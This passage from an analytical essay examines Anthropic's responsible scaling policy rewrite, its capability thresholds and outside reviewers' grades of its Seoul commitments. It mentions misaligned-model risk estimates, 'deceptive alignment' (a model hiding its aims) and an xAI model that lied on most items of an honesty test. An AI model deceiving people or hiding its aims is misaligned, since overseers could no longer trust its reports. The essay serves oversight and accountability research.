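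The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more distrustful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August 2026 report, he writes that he no longer takes such documents literally. He expects the company to change a threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below the line. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count. The record since February partly fits his prediction, since Anthropic has reworded two of its four thresholds while its models were approaching them. It publishes each change with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. Even so, outsiders have little to hold the company to if it can change a threshold when a model gets near.

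### Commitments II and IV after the rewrite

On a narrow reading, Anthropic still does what Commitment II asks, because it wrote the thresholds, assesses its own models against them and publishes the results. But the commitment defines a threshold in terms of adequate mitigation, and Anthropic's account of adequate mitigation is now in the policy's column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic may continue without meeting that standard if it explains why the benefits justify the risk. If a company will accept a risk for large enough benefits, or because its rivals are careless, it has not deemed that risk intolerable.

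Under the Seoul commitments, companies may define thresholds by deployment context and other relevant factors. Anthropic could reply that competitors' behaviour is one such factor, but this is a stretch. Although companies may choose where to set a threshold, nothing in the text suggests that they may treat crossing it as acceptable.

The threshold for non-novel weapons is the best preserved. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, without conditions, but it has dropped the version 2 rule requiring it to withdraw a model if interim protections fail.

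The mismatch is plainer with Commitment IV, the promise to hold back a model whose remaining risk would not stay below the threshold. Anthropic now makes such a promise only in the two Appendix A scenarios that require delay. It hasn't withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, so the original promise still stands, but its own policy no longer has a general rule for keeping it.

The clause that lets companies change their approach covers part of Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic announced the rewrite, gave its reasons and keeps a public log of changes, so it met the transparency requirement. Its point about ambiguous tests is also the kind of reason the signatories had in mind, since they expected approaches to change with the science. Unclear tests justify less precise thresholds or a wider margin of safety, but they don't explain why a company should be free to continue past a threshold it knows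 it has crossed. Anthropic bases that part of its case on competition and slow government action, which the clause doesn't mention.

The Frontier Compliance Framework has capability tiers for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which have no thresholds in the RSP. It also has some legal force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the law lets each developer define its own tiers and decide how to respond when a model reaches one, so it does not restore a duty to stop.

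### Which thresholds Anthropic has crossed

Anthropic treats its most capable models as past CB-1, its threshold for non-novel weapons. In its testing report for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It placed the model below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The outlet thought another disclosure was more serious. For eleven months, Anthropic had left its filters for chemical and biological weapons off in conversations with contractors. Under the new policy, the consequence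 was that Anthropic published this gap. At least part of those eleven months fell under version 2.2, which required ASL-3 safeguards but allowed access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and trusted users. Whether the gap broke those older rules depends on how well the access controls and monitoring worked.

Anthropic reported in August that it had not reached the automated R&D threshold. According to a summary by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic found that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, and that research was going significantly faster than it would without AI, though less than twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

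METR checked the analysis using a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier review of the February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was more critical and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

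Researchers disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, because the estimates are close to it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the figures in the private report imply a 1.97-fold acceleration, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 is also about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it, a view published on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating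 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Four days later, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. In a testing report dated the day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

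Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Some of the measures it plans for this threshold were already under way, including the security research projects, which it had launched by April. It is unclear whether the declaration makes outside review compulsory, because that requirement applies to a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not named one. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should at least have to address this question.

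Outsiders can't check the decision. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information on such grounds, but here the public gets a verdict with little of the evidence behind it.

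### The pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. In the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation of models, and that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. He does not tie the delay to any RSP threshold, though Anthropic had declared one met twenty days earlier.

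## How the Seoul Tracker and other reviewers graded Anthropic

Outside reviewers have asked whether Anthropic did what it promised in Seoul and whether what it did is any good. These questions can have different answers, because a company could set thresholds as promised but make them too high to be useful, or have excellent safety practices but break the promise by never writing a threshold down. Three groups have graded Anthropic against its rivals. It came first or joint first each time, but none gave it an overall letter grade above B-.

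### Whether Anthropic kept its promise

The Midas Project (2025) built the Seoul Tracker, a report card on the sixteen original signatories, for the 10 February 2025 deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies received an F. Anthropic, whose RSP was then at version 2.0, received the highest grade, a B-.

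Ten companies fell short but only six got Fs, so at least four must have missed part of the promise without failing outright. The announcement does not list the six companies that fulfilled every component, but Anthropic was probably one of them, since it had the best grade and had published its policy months before the deadline. If it was, the letter grade mostly reflects something other than compliance, because a company that had done everything it promised would hardly get a B- for it.

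Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's executive director and the Tracker's creator, described the grades in much the same way. On the forum LessWrong, he asked readers not to take them too seriously and called them "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. He thought both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. He wrote that many supporters of such policies hope companies will compete on safety to win talent and public trust, but he saw little urgency and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

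The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies. Vagueness affects compliance as well as quality, because under the Seoul text it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If Anthropic did get full marks for compliance, the graders must have read that condition leniently.

The other half of the criticism fits version 2.0 well, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks or for helping state weapons programmes. The same announcement praised many companies, including Anthropic, for specifically addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cybersecurity, model autonomy and deceptive alignment (a model hiding its real aims). But on cyberattacks, Anthropic had only committed to keep studying the risk. Commitment II calls for a threshold, which is harder to set than it is to address a risk in a policy.

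Two other groups cover compliance only briefly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts Anthropic among twelve companies that fulfilled the commitment to publish a framework, and names six that had not. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes adherence to the Seoul commitments as one of ten indicators of how openly companies share information. But the institute publishes grades only for whole domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing doesn't show how it did on Seoul.

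### How good the thresholds are

SaferAI's scores are the most detailed outside assessment of the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. At least two researchers reviewed every score after the first pass.

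Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers graded Anthropic on version 2.2 of its RSP. They considered using its Frontier Compliance Framework but chose the RSP because it was more comprehensive.

These percentages look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 51%, so Anthropic could have improved a good deal by copying its competitors.

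The overall ranking is a poor guide to how companies did on thresholds, though. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and Anthropic's lead comes from governance (49%) and risk treatment (41%), which covers safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic scored 21% in risk analysis and evaluation, the group that contains most of the criteria on thresholds. That was behind OpenAI (28%) and Meta (27%) and level with Google DeepMind and xAI. The researchers put the best achievable score in this group at 28%, the same as OpenAI's. That must be too low, because other companies beat OpenAI on several of the group's criteria, which means the overall figure of 51% is probably a little low too.

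The individual criteria show where Anthropic lost marks:

| Criterion | Anthropic | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| State how much risk the company will accept | Below 10% | 22% (Meta) |
| Describe capability thresholds in words | 50% | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) |
| Say how well safeguards against misuse must work | 50% | 75% (OpenAI) |
| Show that each threshold and its safeguards keep risk acceptable | 10% or less | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
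| Commit to stopping if safeguards fall short | 50% | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) |
| Say how often the company will test its models | 100% | 100% (Anthropic) |

Anthropic did best on testing, where it was the only company to set a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computation. This supports the view that assessing breaches was the strongest part of its response to Commitment II. It did worst at stating how much risk it would tolerate and explaining why its safeguards would keep risk below that level. No company stated a tolerance that combined the probability of a harm with its severity. Almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept, a criterion close to the Seoul expectation that companies consult trusted actors.

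Stelling and colleagues also criticised the footnote that let Anthropic lower its Required Safeguards if a competitor was less careful. They argued that such clauses, which OpenAI also had, tie a company's standards to what the rest of the industry does. More generally, they thought the frameworks worked better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

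The method has a large limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. They checked whether a framework describes the right processes, not how well the company designed them. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, though this doesn't affect Anthropic's score.

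Johnston made this complaint about Anthropic's thresholds after the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025. His main example was AI R&D-4, the threshold in version 2.2 for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, a model that reached this threshold would require the company to make a case about misalignment but not to add protection against misuse, which worried Johnston perhaps even more than misalignment.

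He would have set the threshold much lower, at the ability to complete software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which version 2.0 had treated only as a checkpoint. He thought models were already at about that level. The lower threshold would have given Anthropic some practice in carrying out its policy before it faced what he called "an endless supply of fully automated remote workers".

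Johnston's case for an early warning is a good argument for a lower threshold with modest requirements. It is a weaker argument for calling AI R&D-4 a breach of Commitment II, which requires a limit. The signatories left each company to decide where risk becomes intolerable, and Anthropic could reasonably say that two-to-eight-hour software tasks fall well short of that point.

### How reviewers judged the 2026 rewrite

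A panel of experts graded Anthropic for the AI Safety Index before and after version 3.0. In the December 2025 edition, published while version 2.2 was in force, Anthropic got a C+ overall. Lee (2025), in *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, reported for the *Los Angeles Times* that Anthropic and OpenAI were the two Bay Area companies with the highest marks. In July 2026 Anthropic got another C+ and ranked first alone, with a score of 2.66, where a B- is worth 2.7.

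For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, when version 3.3 of the RSP was in force. It used public documents and a survey that Anthropic and four other companies completed. Seven outside experts graded the domains closest to their expertise. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

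Anthropic received a B- for safety frameworks, the highest grade of the nine. The panel found its framework the most detailed and credited the company for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and arranging outside reviews. But it also harshly criticized the rewrite. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by replacing a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors.

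Reviewers also described the weakening of pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as a "moving goalpost", which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) worded as "moving the goalposts". Two of the institute's recommendations to Anthropic bear directly on Commitments II and IV: restore the pause commitment, and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

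Anthropic weakened its central promise and still got the best grade for its framework, partly because every rival with a serious framework had weakened its own. The panel was also grading much more than the pause, and GovAI noted in its review of version 3.0 that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing mitigations. The overall grade is even less sensitive to the rewrite because safety frameworks are only one of six domains. The institute also added two indicators and one panel member between the two editions, so the unchanged C+ is poor evidence that nothing important changed.

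The panel's leanings may have affected its grades. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Those leanings might make the grades harsher for every company, but they don't explain why Anthropic came first. And whatever the reviewers' sympathies, anyone can check their main criticism of the pause by comparing the two versions of the policy.

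The watchdog behind the Seoul Tracker responded to the rewrite with an essay instead of a new grade. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accuses OpenAI and Google of evading their rules, xAI of ignoring its rules, and Anthropic of changing them. The most blatant case was xAI, whose framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models.

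Anthropic did nothing like that, yet Gallagher considers its case the most important because current law has no remedy for it. Anthropic complies with California's SB 53 through the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says sets out tiers of risk without binding mitigations. It left its more detailed promises in the voluntary RSP, where it could drop them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Such a finding means very little if a company can choose promises that are easy to keep.

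Johnston had raised a similar question about Google DeepMind a year earlier. In February 2025, the company published a framework in which it described some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Johnston asked whether he had missed language in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises when others were doing worse, and whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfilled the commitment. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in version 3.0 of its RSP. By that standard, the rewritten policy would be hard to call fully compliant, and the B- from 2025 should not be applied to it.

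SaferAI's 34% should not carry over to version 3.0 either. Anthropic shared the top score on the criterion for stopping when safeguards fall short, but that score rested on a commitment that no longer exists in that form. Other scores might have gone up, since version 3.0 added Risk Reports and the researchers reward transparency. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its company ratings in July 2026.

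### Anthropic's side

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to any of these grades. The Axios article includes a response from Mistral, which objected that the index penalises open models, but none from Anthropic. The company's general defence of the rewrite is the closest thing to an answer.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also dislikes strict commitments for a reason the graders mostly don't consider. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he says the earlier policy put Anthropic under heavy pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous pause, the people who judge whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to decide it hasn't. Karnofsky does not believe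 Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

This is a serious point against simply awarding more marks for stricter promises, and a good argument for having someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That would relieve the pressure without giving up the promise. Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards as well, much as a private board writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that the company's old requirements failed because they applied to Anthropic alone.

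Anthropic has been accused of keeping two sets of rules. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page justifies the division by saying that the RSP sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. The division isn't improper, but it means that the more ambitious document is the one Anthropic can change most freely.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has published Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress openly. This is unlikely to satisfy reviewers whose main objection is that AI companies grade their own work.

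### Where the graders agree

All three groups put Anthropic at or near the top but consider its thresholds too imprecise. The three findings are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading.

The reviewers differ over what matters most. SaferAI wants companies to state how much risk they accept, while the institute's panel gives more weight to whether a company will keep its commitments. Johnston later complained that a threshold can be clear enough and still too high, a problem that neither of the other methods is well suited to detect.

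| Grader | RSP version | What the grade measures | Anthropic's result | Criticism of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 2.0 | Mainly the quality of the policy, with a check on compliance | B-, highest of 16 | Vague and non-comprehensive |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 | How much of a mature risk policy the framework contains | 34%, highest of 12 | Little on how much risk is acceptable |
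| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 2.2 | Safety practices across the company | C+, joint highest | Rarely quantitative, across the industry |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 3.0 to 3.3 | Safety practices across the company | C+ overall and B- for its framework, both highest of 9 | Still qualitative, with a weaker promise to pause |
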